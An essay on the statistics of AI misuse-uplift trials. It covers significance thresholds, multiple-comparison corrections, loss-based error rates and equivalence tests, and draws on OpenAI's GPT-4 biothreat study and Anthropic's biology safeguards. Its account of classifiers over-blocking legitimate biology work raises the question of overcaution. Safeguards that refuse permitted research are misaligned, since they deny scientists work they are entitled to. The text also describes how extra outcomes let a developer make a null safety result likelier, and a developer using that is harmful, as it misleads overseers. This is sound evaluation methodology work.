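Using the exaggeration ratio on a real study requires a plausible estimate of the true effect from a source other than the study itself. Such an estimate is hard to find for uplift, because the earlier studies are few, mostly small and about older models. Lakens (2025) doubts that the calculation is much use in practice, and notes with surprise that Gelman himself has since described it as having rhetorical value and said he would not use it as a method. A reader can still run it for several assumed effects to see how much a significant result depends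 on the most optimistic one.

Researchers who use an exaggerated result to plan the next study will make that study too small. For the chatbot with a true effect of 0.5 SD, statistically significant pilots with ten people per arm would show an effect of about 1.1 SD on average. A researcher who believed that number would calculate that 14 people per arm were enough for 80 percent power with a two-sided t test at 5 percent, but the true effect requires 64 per arm.

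## The case for strict correction across many outcomes

A false positive from a small study always looks like a large effect, because smaller differences don't reach significance. If each outcome is tested at 5 percent, the probability of at least one false positive rises from 5 percent with one outcome to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, with ten unrelated outcomes.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives an example with 12 outcomes and four subgroups. Testing every outcome in every subgroup takes 48 tests. With a 5 percent significance threshold for each test, a study of an AI system with no effect would produce 2.4 false positives on average. Uplift studies can easily involve this many tests because they often score several aspects of several tasks, and sometimes analyze novices and experts separately.

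Many of the tests never appear in the published paper. After seeing the data, a researcher can leave out an unusual participant, move a pass mark or adjust for prior experience, and each choice creates another opportunity for an effect to appear by chance. The researcher may do this in good faith, since the analysis that shows an effect tends to look like the sensible one. The remedy is to make the choices before knowing who is in which arm, as Hong and colleagues did when they lowered a pass mark in the Active Site trial.

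According to the guidelines, when researchers in the social and behavioral sciences tested published claims again with new data, only about half held up, and the new effects were typically less than half the size of the originals. Even with the same data, only 34 percent of reanalyses closely matched the original estimate, although 74 percent reached the same qualitative conclusion. There is little reason to expect uplift research to do better, because the field is younger, its studies are smaller, and few researchers will repeat a trial of a model that is already out of date. A false alarm could lead a company to withhold a model from biologists who would use it for medicine, or lead a government to regulate a danger that would not show up in a second study.

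### A threshold of 0.005

The guidelines, published in May 2026, cover trials of how AI affects people's performance in any field. For a novel claim that AI caused an effect, they set the threshold at P < 0.005, a tenth of the usual level, and recommend planning sample sizes around it. The reasons given are that early studies set precedents, that analysts in a new field have many choices to make, and that decisions about deploying AI depend on the results. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. (A preregistered trial is one whose plan the researchers file publicly before collecting data.) They also recommend describing evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong, instead of as significant or not significant.

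Benjamin, Berger and colleagues proposed the 0.005 threshold in *Redefine statistical significance* (2017) for claims of new discoveries across the sciences. They would call a result between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive" and treat it as ambiguous. *Justify your alpha* (2018), a reply from Lakens and other critics, sums up the two arguments behind the proposal.

One argument for strict correction is that a P value near 0.05 is weak evidence. By a standard bound that holds under fairly general assumptions, a result with P = 0.05 is at most about 2.5 times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. For P = 0.005, the maximum is about 14 times.

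A stricter threshold also lowers the share of significant results that are false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible effects of AI, of which 100 are real, and each study has 80 percent power in a two-sided test at 5 percent. They will find 80 of the real effects and 45 false ones (5 percent of 900), so 36 percent of their discoveries will be wrong. At a 0.5 percent threshold, the same studies would find 50 real effects and four or five false ones, so about 8 percent would be wrong. The problem is worse in small studies. A study with 25 people per arm has roughly 30 percent power to detect an effect of 0.4 SD, and with that power the 5 percent threshold would yield 30 real effects and 45 false ones.

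All of this depends on how many of the effects are real, and the proposal was meant for novel claims with fairly low prior odds. If half of the 1,000 effects were real, only 6 percent of the discoveries at the ordinary threshold and 80 percent power would be false. Uplift claims don't obviously have low prior odds. Few people would be surprised if a good chatbot helped biologists answer written questions about biology, though they might be more surprised if it helped a novice complete months of laboratory work. The argument for 0.005 is therefore stronger for some uplift claims than for others.

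The stricter threshold also requires a larger sample. An effect that a study could detect with 80 percent power at 0.05 has only 50 percent power at 0.005 (two-sided, normal curve), and restoring the 80 percent takes about 70 percent more participants. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 SD when nobody knows what to expect. Detecting an effect of that size at 0.005 with 80 percent power takes roughly 170 to 300 people in each arm, whereas the largest misuse trial so far had 153 in total.

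In the guidelines' example of low power, a study with 30 people per arm has less than a 20 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 SD. That figure fits the guidelines' own significance threshold of 0.005, where power is about 10 percent, but not the conventional two-sided 5 percent threshold, where power is about 33 percent. By the guidelines' own account, nobody has yet shown that following them improves research, and they need expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses them to design studies or set policy.

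### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

The best-known argument over correction began in January 2024, when OpenAI published its test of whether GPT-4 helps people find information about making biological threats. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet and the other half to use only the internet, which left 25 people in each arm. Only the experts had the unrestricted research version of the model. About 10 percent of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1 percent of the experts'.

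Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to the release of an agent. Each participant did all five in random order, which typically took about three hours. An expert who didn't know which answers had come from people with GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. A second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader also checked them. OpenAI recorded the time taken and asked participants to rate the difficulty of each task, which made five metrics in all.

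Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher for the experts and 0.41 points higher for the students. OpenAI suspected that some of the gain in completeness came from the length of the model's answers, since people who search the web don't always write down everything they find. Innovation scores were low in every arm, and there was no clear difference in time or perceived difficulty.

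OpenAI compared the arms with one-sided t tests for each metric, task and cohort. No difference was significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests, and the rank-based Mann-Whitney test gave the same result. But OpenAI notes in a footnote to the accuracy result that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not needed to adjust for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant."

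The footnote doesn't specify which difference it means, and the sentence it belongs to gives both the experts' gain and the students'. It almost certainly isn't the students' gain alone. With 25 people per arm, a one-sided t test at 5 percent needs a gap of about 0.47 SD, so a gain of 0.25 points would be significant only if the students' totals had an SD of about half a point on a 10-point scale. The experts' gain would be significant with any SD below about 1.9 points, which is much easier to believe. (The footnote could also refer to the two cohorts combined.)

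OpenAI concluded that the research version of GPT-4 might help experts find such information, and that the uplift was at most mild. Others reported the result more simply. A LessWrong post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, though its author later added a note about the dispute over the statistics. Walsh described both the OpenAI and RAND studies as concluding that a chatbot gave users no advantage, then pointed out that OpenAI's result would have been significant without the correction. Vaccaro and colleagues list the study with an uplift ratio of 1.15, "not significant", and don't mention the correction.

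### How the Bonferroni correction works

The correction limits the chance of even one false positive in a whole set of tests, which statisticians call a family. It takes three steps:

1. Count the tests in the family.
2. Add up their false positive rates. The chance that at least one test gives a false positive can't be greater than this sum, however the tests are related.
3. Choose a rate for each test that makes the sum 5 percent, which means dividing 0.05 by the number of tests.

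With five tests, a Bonferroni correction requires each P value to be below 0.01 instead of 0.05. The method is simple and works for any set of tests, but it is stricter than necessary when the outcomes are related, because related outcomes tend to produce false positives together.

How strict OpenAI's correction was depends on how many tests it counted, but its write-up gives neither that number nor the corrected threshold. The natural reading of its description is that it counted all 50 combinations of five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts, which would make the threshold 0.001. A researcher could also defend counting fewer tests. The table shows the power that each count would leave for detecting an effect of 0.70 SD, which a study with 25 people per arm can detect 80 percent of the time without correction.

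| Family of tests | Number | Alpha for each test | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total accuracy, experts only | 1 | 0.05 | 80% |
| Total accuracy, each cohort | 2 | 0.025 | 70% |
| Accuracy on each task, one cohort | 5 | 0.01 | 56% |
| Accuracy on each task, both cohorts | 10 | 0.005 | 46% |
| Every metric and task, one cohort | 25 | 0.002 | 35% |
| Every metric and task, both cohorts | 50 | 0.001 | 27% |

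(These are illustrative calculations for one-sided tests, using the normal curve. The t distribution gives about 25 percent in the last row.)

Correcting for all 50 comparisons raises the minimum detectable effect from 0.70 to 1.11 SD. Restoring 80 percent power to detect a 0.70 SD effect would take about 63 people per arm instead of 25. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample could detect only very large effects.

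### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, thought that OpenAI had misanalyzed its data and should have been more worried by the results. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is for researchers who test many unrelated comparisons without a hypothesis and report whichever one worked. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, which was that GPT-4 makes people more accurate. A single t test on all the accuracy scores would have addressed it, and the footnote indicates that the result would have been significant. Marcus called this the reverse of p-hacking, because a needless correction, probably made by mistake, had made a significant result look weak.

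He is right that the correction doesn't fit the question. Testing 50 comparisons separately is a way to find out which metric improved on which task for which people, but a company deciding whether a model is dangerous mostly wants to know whether people do better overall. The tests also covered self-rated difficulty, and few people would treat a change in self-rated difficulty as a sign of danger. Every extra metric makes it harder for a difference in accuracy to reach significance. A sixth metric would have given OpenAI 60 tests and lowered the threshold for accuracy to about 0.0008, even though the accuracy scores were the same.

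The choice of correction matters more in misuse research than in medicine, because strict correction protects the public much better from false claims of benefit than from false claims of safety. A drug company usually gains from a false positive, so strict correction works against its interests. A company that tests its own chatbot for danger gains from a null result, and under strict correction it can make one more likely by measuring more outcomes.

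The objection is weaker when it treats total accuracy as if it had been the only test, because OpenAI's report names no primary outcome. Suppose a chatbot has no effect, and a researcher averages each of the five metrics over the tasks, separately for each of the two cohorts, and picks the best of the ten results. The chance that this result is significant in a one-sided test at 5 percent is about 30 percent if the metrics have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, and about 40 percent if they are unrelated.

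Marcus could fairly reply that accuracy was always the obvious choice, and OpenAI lists it first among its metrics. That greatly reduces the concern about multiple comparisons, but there is still a choice between the experts, the students and everyone together. Picking the best of those three afterward gives a false positive rate of about 11 percent, roughly double the nominal rate. The total accuracy result therefore needs some correction, but far less than a fiftyfold one. The footnote doesn't give a P value, so we can't tell whether the result would also pass a threshold of 0.005.

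Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. The share of experts with high accuracy scores was larger with GPT-4 on all five tasks, and he compares this to five coin flips that all come up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks. If the stronger biologists were assigned to the GPT-4 arm by chance, that arm would tend to do better on every task. With a correlation of 0.5 between people's scores on different tasks, the GPT-4 arm would come out ahead on all five about one time in six even if the chatbot had no effect.

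The same problem affects a colleague's remark, quoted by Marcus, that nine of the ten comparisons went in the same direction. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least nine of the ten would favor it only about 1 percent of the time. With the same correlation within each cohort, this would happen about 8 percent of the time.

Marcus also points to one task on which 4 of 25 experts got a high score with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 without it, and describes the experts with GPT-4 as four times more likely to succeed. A one-sided Fisher's exact test gives P = 0.17 before any correction. He picked out the task after seeing the results, and correcting for multiple outcomes is meant to prevent this kind of claim.

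Still, a strict methodologist could accept Marcus's proposed remedy of a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test with no Bonferroni correction. Until someone runs that study, "suggestive" is a good description of OpenAI's accuracy result.

### Alternatives to Bonferroni

Researchers can limit false positives without giving up so much power. In an invented study with five tasks, the one-sided P values are 0.020 for task A, 0.004 for B, 0.30 for C, 0.011 for D and 0.030 for E. Without correction, four of the five would be significant at 5 percent. The table shows the results under each method.

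| Method | Rule | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Every P value must be at most 0.01 | B |
| Holm | The limit loosens after each success | B and D |
| One primary outcome, task A | Only A counts as the main test, at 0.05 | A |
| Ordered testing, A to E | Test at 0.05 until one fails | A and B |
| Composite score | One test of the average, at 0.05 | The average (P = 0.008) |
| False discovery rate | The limit grows with rank | A, B, D and E |

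Holm's method starts with the smallest P value and compares it with 0.05/5, as Bonferroni does. If that passes, the next smallest is compared with 0.05/4, then the next with 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. Here B passes the 0.01 threshold and D passes 0.0125, but A fails at 0.0167. Holm gives the same protection against a false positive as Bonferroni and never finds fewer results, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for a set of tests like this. Holm would not have changed OpenAI's result, because its first step is the same as Bonferroni's and none of OpenAI's comparisons passed it.

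Naming one primary outcome avoids the correction, and the guidelines call for either this or a composite whose weights the researchers fix in advance. They also advise against searching for new metrics when the first ones show nothing. The drawback is that the main result then depends on guessing the right outcome. A researcher who had named task C would have found no effect, despite four promising results on other outcomes. Even a well-chosen outcome can produce a weak test. In the Active Site trial, so few people completed all three core tasks that the main test had little power.

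In ordered testing, researchers rank their outcomes in advance and test each at the full 5 percent level, but they must stop at the first result that isn't significant. In the example they stop at C, so D and E don't count, even though D has a smaller P value than A. OpenAI could have tested the experts' total accuracy first and the students' second. If the footnote does refer to the experts, the first test would have been significant.

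A composite score is often the best choice for a small study, because averaging reduces noise as well as the number of tests. If scores on five tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the SD of each person's average is about 77 percent of the SD on a single task. With 25 people per arm and a one-sided test at 5 percent, the minimum detectable effect falls from 0.70 to 0.54 single-task SDs. The P value of 0.008 in the table assumes the same correlation. But an average can hide what matters most. If a chatbot removes the one obstacle that stops most attackers and does nothing for the other four tasks, averaging shrinks the effect to a fifth of its size. A composite that included OpenAI's innovation scores, which were low for everyone, would also have diluted the gain in accuracy. (Partial pooling, a Bayesian method, keeps the tasks separate but lets each estimate borrow information from the others.)

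False discovery rate control instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the P values from smallest to largest. In a family of five, it compares the smallest with 0.01, the second smallest with 0.02 and so on. It then finds the largest P value that meets its limit and declares that result and all those with smaller P values significant. In the example, E passes because 0.030 is below the fourth limit of 0.04. The procedure differs most from Bonferroni and Holm in large families with many moderate effects. If ten of 50 comparisons had P values of 0.009, all ten would pass, whereas none would pass under Bonferroni or Holm. The procedure suits a study that is looking for tasks to investigate further, but it is less suitable for a headline claim about one task.

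Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that any correction be lenient, because a strict one can hide a real danger. They also ask researchers to publish raw and corrected P values along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. This takes little extra work and would have made the argument about OpenAI's study much shorter. Researchers would still have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that decision affects the size of the follow-up that Marcus wanted. To detect an effect of 0.5 SD on experts' total accuracy with 80 percent power, a single preregistered test would need about 50 experts per arm if one-sided at a threshold of 0.05, and about 107 if two-sided at the guidelines' threshold of 0.005.

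## The case for setting error rates by the cost of a miss

A strict threshold protects against false alarms, but in safety testing, clearing a dangerous model may be a worse mistake. OpenAI made this argument in 2024, in the same write-up where it applied a Bonferroni correction to its results. It wanted the GPT-4 study to serve as a "tripwire" that would signal when a model called for caution and further testing. OpenAI wrote that many modern statistical methods aim to prevent false positives and p-hacking, but that in tests of model risk "false negatives are potentially much more costly than false positives" because they make the tripwire less reliable.

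Vaccaro and colleagues go further and want uplift studies to "invert the usual priorities of behavioral science". With an alpha of 5 percent and a beta of 20 percent, the risk of missing a real effect is four times the risk of declaring a false one. They want researchers to choose the smallest effect that would be a safety concern and plan for at least 95 percent power to detect it, with alpha still at 5 percent. Many Registered Reports, studies that a journal agrees to publish before the results are in, already meet that standard. Vaccaro and colleagues also prefer lenient corrections because they want to avoid missing real effects.

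A miss may also do harm by making people less careful. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) warns that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security and so raise the chance that someone uses a biological weapon. It criticizes inadequate benchmarks and too much faith in the difficulty of hands-on laboratory work as a barrier, but an underpowered trial that finds "no significant uplift" could have the same effect.

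The proposal for 95 percent power is more conventional than it sounds, because it keeps alpha at 5 percent and lowers beta to the same level by adding participants. To detect an effect of 0.5 SD with a two-sided t test at 5 percent, researchers need about 105 people per arm for 95 percent power, compared with 64 for 80 percent. If they can recruit only 25 per arm, they would have to raise alpha to about 45 percent (one-sided, using a normal approximation) to get 95 percent power for that effect. Whether that would be sensible depends on how harmful a false positive would be compared with a miss.

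### A rule for the smallest expected loss

Suppose that a model is either harmless, with no uplift, or dangerous, with uplift of a stated size. After a trial, the developer either flags the model, which means adding safeguards, or clears it. Flagging a harmless model costs F and clearing a dangerous one costs M. The correct decisions cost nothing, on the assumption that safeguards work. The best decision then follows in three steps:

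1. Start with p, the probability before the trial that the model is dangerous. The odds of danger are p / (1 − p).
2. Multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the trial's result would be with a dangerous model divided by how probable it would be with a harmless one. This gives the odds of danger after the trial.
3. Compare the expected costs. Clearing the model costs M times the new probability of danger, and flagging it costs F times the new probability that it is harmless. Flagging is cheaper when the new odds of danger are greater than F / M.

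Put together, the steps give:

flag the model if: likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

No other rule has a lower expected loss, because this one picks the option with the lower expected loss for every possible result. Alpha and beta follow from the prior, the losses from a miss and a false alarm, and the size of the study, so the developer doesn't choose them.

### An example with 25 people per arm

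Suppose a trial has 25 people per arm, like each of OpenAI's two cohorts. A dangerous model adds 0.5 SD to people's scores, one model in ten is dangerous, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The right-hand side of the rule is then 9 × 1/100, or 0.09, so the developer should flag the model even if the result is up to 11 times as likely with a harmless model as with a dangerous one.

To apply the rule, the developer has to turn the likelihood ratio into a difference between the arms. If the observed gap is g, the dangerous effect is d and the standard error is SE, the normal curve gives:

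likelihood ratio = exp(d × (g − d/2) / SE²)

With 25 people per arm, SE² is 2/25, or 0.08. The ratio falls to 0.09 when g is about −0.14 SD. The developer should therefore flag the model unless the AI arm scored at least 0.14 SD below the control arm. This rule flags about 68 percent of harmless models and misses about 1 percent of dangerous ones.

A trial in which the two arms tie exactly shows why that makes sense, though it looks absurd to anyone used to an alpha of 5 percent. The tie lowers the probability of danger from 10 percent to 2.3 percent. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are worth adding whenever that probability is above 1 in 101, so they are worth adding even after a tie. In OpenAI's study, both cohorts were more accurate on average with GPT-4, so with these numbers the tripwire would have gone off for both.

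The next table gives the best rule for trials of different sizes, with the same prior and losses. Expected loss is the average loss per model tested, where one false alarm counts as a loss of 1.

| People per arm | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trial, every model flagged | 100% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 94% | 0.3% | 0.88 |
| 25 | 68% | 1.2% | 0.74 |
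| 77 | 22% | 1.0% | 0.30 |
| 150 | 5% | 0.3% | 0.08 |

(These are illustrative calculations for one-sided rules, using the normal curve.)

A developer that puts safeguards on every model without testing any has an expected loss of 0.90. The trial with 25 people per arm reduces this loss by 0.16, so it's worth running only if it costs less than about a sixth as much as a false alarm. With ten people per arm, the trial barely reduces the loss, because hardly any result could change the decision.

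With 25 people per arm and a one-sided test at the conventional 5 percent threshold, the developer would miss 45 percent of dangerous models. The expected loss would be about 4.6, five times the loss from skipping the trial and flagging every model. The design that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, a one-sided test with 87 people per arm, flags 5 percent of harmless models and misses 5 percent of dangerous ones, for an expected loss of about 0.55. The best rule for the same sample size flags 18 percent of harmless models but misses only 0.9 percent of dangerous ones, which reduces the expected loss to 0.25.

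An alpha of 5 percent is about right in a trial with 150 people per arm, because a trial that large separates harmless from dangerous models well enough for the developer to use a strict threshold.

### What a false alarm costs

In the example, a false alarm does a small, fixed amount of harm, but people who use AI for biology might disagree. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users but accepted that because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic", as its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the over-blocking became a running joke, and some users reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

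In August Anthropic retrained its classifier, the smaller AI system that detects risky requests, and the number of diverted biology queries fell by about 85 percent. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't. Anthropic therefore acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It also believes AI can do the most good in biology and medicine. If safeguards delay a treatment, people could die because of a false alarm.

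The best reply is that a false alarm does less harm when the safeguards are more precise. Anthropic says the alternative to its broad classifier was to hold the model back for weeks or months, which would have hurt users in every other field too. If the 85 percent reduction in diverted queries from better classifiers cut the cost of a false alarm by the same share, the cost ratio in the example would rise from 100 to about 670, and the best rule would flag 94 percent of harmless models instead of 68 percent. Safeguards this precise make sense for nearly every model, whatever a small trial finds.

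But if a developer flags most models, a flag is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. In the example with 25 people per arm, the developer flags 71 percent of all models, and only 14 percent of those are dangerous, compared with 10 percent of all models. Under the conventional one-sided test, 55 percent of the flagged models would be dangerous. An outsider would be right to take a flag from the conventional test more seriously, even though that test misses nearly half of the dangerous models.

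Anthropic (2026), explaining a revision of its safety policy, wrote that it had added safeguards when it wasn't sure a model had crossed a danger threshold. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty weakened the case. A few percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold may justify a company's own precautions but not convince a rival or a legislature to act.

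Different decisions can have different thresholds, though. Adding a classifier by mistake does fairly little harm, and setting off OpenAI's tripwire by mistake would have done even less, since it was meant to lead to caution and more testing. A mistaken law might do a lot of harm. If a false alarm were as harmful as a miss, the rule would set alpha at 1.7 percent for the same trial and prior, stricter than the usual 5. A reader could therefore accept the 0.005 threshold for published claims that AI causes uplift, and a very loose one for deciding whether to add safeguards.

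### Guesses about costs and priors

The objection I find hardest to answer is that nobody knows the numbers this approach requires. The next table changes one assumption at a time in the example with 25 people per arm.

| Assumption changed | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 1.2% |
| A miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm | 20% | 17% |
| A miss costs 1,000 times as much | 96% | 0.02% |
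| 1 percent of models are dangerous | 19% | 19% |
| The dangerous effect is 1 SD | 14% | 0.7% |
| The dangerous effect is 0.25 SD | 99% | 0.1% |

Two sensible people could easily disagree by a factor of ten about how much harm a biological attack would do, or about the chance that a model would enable one. They would then set very different error rates, and the trial couldn't show which of them was right. How large an effect would be dangerous is also a guess. OpenAI wrote that it wasn't clear how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and that the answer would probably change as other technology became easier to get.

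But keeping alpha at 5 percent doesn't avoid the guesswork. With 25 people per arm, a dangerous effect of 0.5 SD and a 10 percent prior that the model is dangerous, a one-sided test at 5 percent is the best rule only if a miss is about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would defend that ratio when a miss could lead to a pandemic. Someone who thinks only 1 percent of models are dangerous could defend the same test with a ratio of about 26. The loss rule at least requires people to state their prior and ratio, so others can dispute them.

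A company bears much of the loss from annoying its customers but only part of the loss from a catastrophe, so the rule that is best for the company would clear dangerous models more often than the rule that is best for the public. This is a reason for a regulator or another outsider to set the cost ratio.

### Whether the decision can be reversed

A miss does less harm if the developer can correct it. Luca Righetti relies on this in his post for METR, where he proposes running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year instead of for every release. If a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers and a later trial finds a danger, the company can tighten the safeguards for everyone. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in that time.

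In the example, suppose a miss would otherwise last five years, the harm builds up evenly, and a new trial after six months is certain to catch it. A miss then does a tenth of the harm. The best rule now flags 20 percent of harmless models instead of 68 percent, and misses 17 percent of dangerous ones instead of 1 percent. So a company with a closed model has some justification for a less cautious rule, provided it actually runs the next trial.

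Righetti says the argument fails when a company can't roll back a release, when the stakes between trials are too high, or when the next trial is too far off. A company that publishes a model's weights can't tighten the safeguards on copies people have already downloaded, but it can correct a false alarm by releasing the weights later. The harm from a miss therefore exceeds the harm from a false alarm by the most for open models.

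Even the release of a closed model is only partly reversible. The company can't take back what users have learned from it, and somebody could steal the weights. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them acknowledges that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing the unprotected biology capabilities.

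Companies can reverse false alarms too, as Anthropic partly did with Fable 5's biology classifier. If later corrections reduce the harm from misses and false alarms by the same factor, the ratio between the two harms doesn't change, and neither does the best rule. Reversibility justifies a less cautious rule only when misses are easier to correct than false alarms.

Tightening safeguards also takes preparation. Righetti thinks that recent classifiers for chemical and biological risks probably took teams of engineers months to build, so companies should develop them before a trial shows that they're needed. Early use also gives a company time to reduce false positives, which tighter safeguards can increase. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the model's new cybersecurity classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

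### Safeguards without proof of uplift

Anthropic has acted on something like the loss rule since May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included tighter security for the model's weights and classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's policy required the stricter standard for any model that reached a danger threshold or that the company hadn't yet shown to be far enough below one.

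Under that policy, uncertainty was a reason to apply safeguards, and Anthropic did not need a statistically significant result first. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, and Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. The company said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold, and it admitted that the classifiers might sometimes block legitimate questions.

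More testing left the risk unclear, and by February 2026 Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, whose results it found ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

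The decisions about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 followed the same logic. Anthropic uses two thresholds for these risks. A model passes CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model passed CB-1, so it treated the model as if it did. It judged that the model did not pass CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and added new biology classifiers to Fable 5.

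The human trials behind these decisions were tiny. One compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. With arms of that size, a two-sided t test at 5 percent has 80 percent power only for effects of about 2.2 SD or more. In another exercise, on defending crops against an engineered disease, every team had the model, and two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with specialists. Anthropic considered this the strongest sign of CB-2 capability from any single evaluation. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. The result is compatible with the worrying possibility that the model made up for the generalists' lack of expertise, but with only six teams, specialists could still have a large advantage. This is weak evidence of danger, but it may be enough to justify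 a safeguard when a miss would be catastrophic.

Anthropic's commitment has since become firmer. In 2025 it said that it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, promises to maintain or improve them for models that pass CB-1. The protections have had gaps, however. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biology classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic until April 2026, eleven months after their introduction. The loss rule assumes that flagging a dangerous model prevents the harm, but with a gap like this, a company can correctly flag a model and still be exposed to much of the risk.

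In September 2026 Anthropic said outright that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, but kept the same biological safeguards on the public version. An outside review, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, objected to the small number of experts behind that judgment and found it highly concerning that Anthropic had not asked any third party to check it.

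The current models keep the same arrangement. Fable 5.2, released in November, has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic again decided that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold. In his commentary on the tests, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with that decision but wants to know what result would have changed it. In one exercise, no plan had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and he could not tell what higher score would have crossed the threshold.

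## The case for equivalence and non-inferiority tests

A company can answer Mowshowitz's question about what result would have changed its decision by setting a margin before the trial starts. The margin is the largest uplift the company would consider too small to matter. The company may then claim that the model is safe on the tested task only if the data show that uplift is below the margin. In this kind of test, the company has to disprove the assumption that uplift is at least as large as the margin, whereas in an ordinary test researchers have to disprove the assumption that there is no uplift.

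Vaccaro and colleagues want equivalence or non-inferiority tests whenever a study finds no significant effect, so that any claim of safety is based on evidence that uplift falls inside "prespecified, policy-relevant bounds". *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the same advice for engineering research. It points out that many computing papers claim equal accuracy with fewer resources, and that a non-significant P value is no evidence for such a claim.

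Reversing the burden of proof also removes the advantage that a small sample gives a company hoping for a null result. If the company recruits few people, it will probably get that result under the ordinary test, but under the reversed test it will probably be unable to claim anything. Suppose the base rate is 20 percent, the margin is 10 percentage points and the chatbot provides no uplift. With 25 people per arm, the company has about a 22 percent chance of showing that uplift is below the margin (one-sided test at 5 percent, normal approximation). With 77 per arm, the chance is still only 46 percent.

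### Two tests and how to read them

An equivalence test asks whether the two arms perform about equally well, with a margin on either side of zero. The usual method, known as two one-sided tests or TOST, works like this:

1. Test the assumption that the AI arm does better by at least the margin.
2. Test the assumption that the AI arm does worse by at least the margin.
3. Declare equivalence only if the data reject both assumptions, each at 5 percent.

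The two tests don't need a Bonferroni correction, because both have to succeed. A reader can get the same answer from a 90 percent confidence interval, which leaves 5 percent at each end. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the arms are equivalent. The engineering guide uses a 95 percent interval, which is stricter because it tests each side at 2.5 percent.

A non-inferiority test checks for a difference in only one direction. The name comes from medicine, where researchers may want to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment isn't worse than the standard one by more than a margin. In misuse studies the concern is that AI improves performance, so the test has to show that the AI arm isn't better by more than the margin, and only the upper end of the confidence interval matters.

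The one-sided test suits misuse better. A chatbot that confuses would-be attackers isn't a safety problem, but it could fail an equivalence test because it lowers their performance. The table shows the outcomes of both tests for some invented results, with a margin of 10 percentage points.

| 90 percent interval for uplift, in points | Significant uplift (one-sided, 5 percent) | Passes non-inferiority | Passes equivalence |
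|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 to 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| −15 to 3 | No | Yes | No |
| −3 to 17 | No | No | No |
| 4 to 20 | Yes | No | No |

In the second row, the uplift is real but too small to matter. Small studies usually produce the result in the fourth row, where the data neither establish uplift nor rule out a dangerous amount of it. The invented study of 20 people is another example. Its uplift wasn't significant, but its 90 percent interval runs from −0.1 to 3.1 points on a 10-point scale. Because the interval extends past the margin of 2 points, the lab can't claim that the chatbot is safe.

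### How many people the tests need

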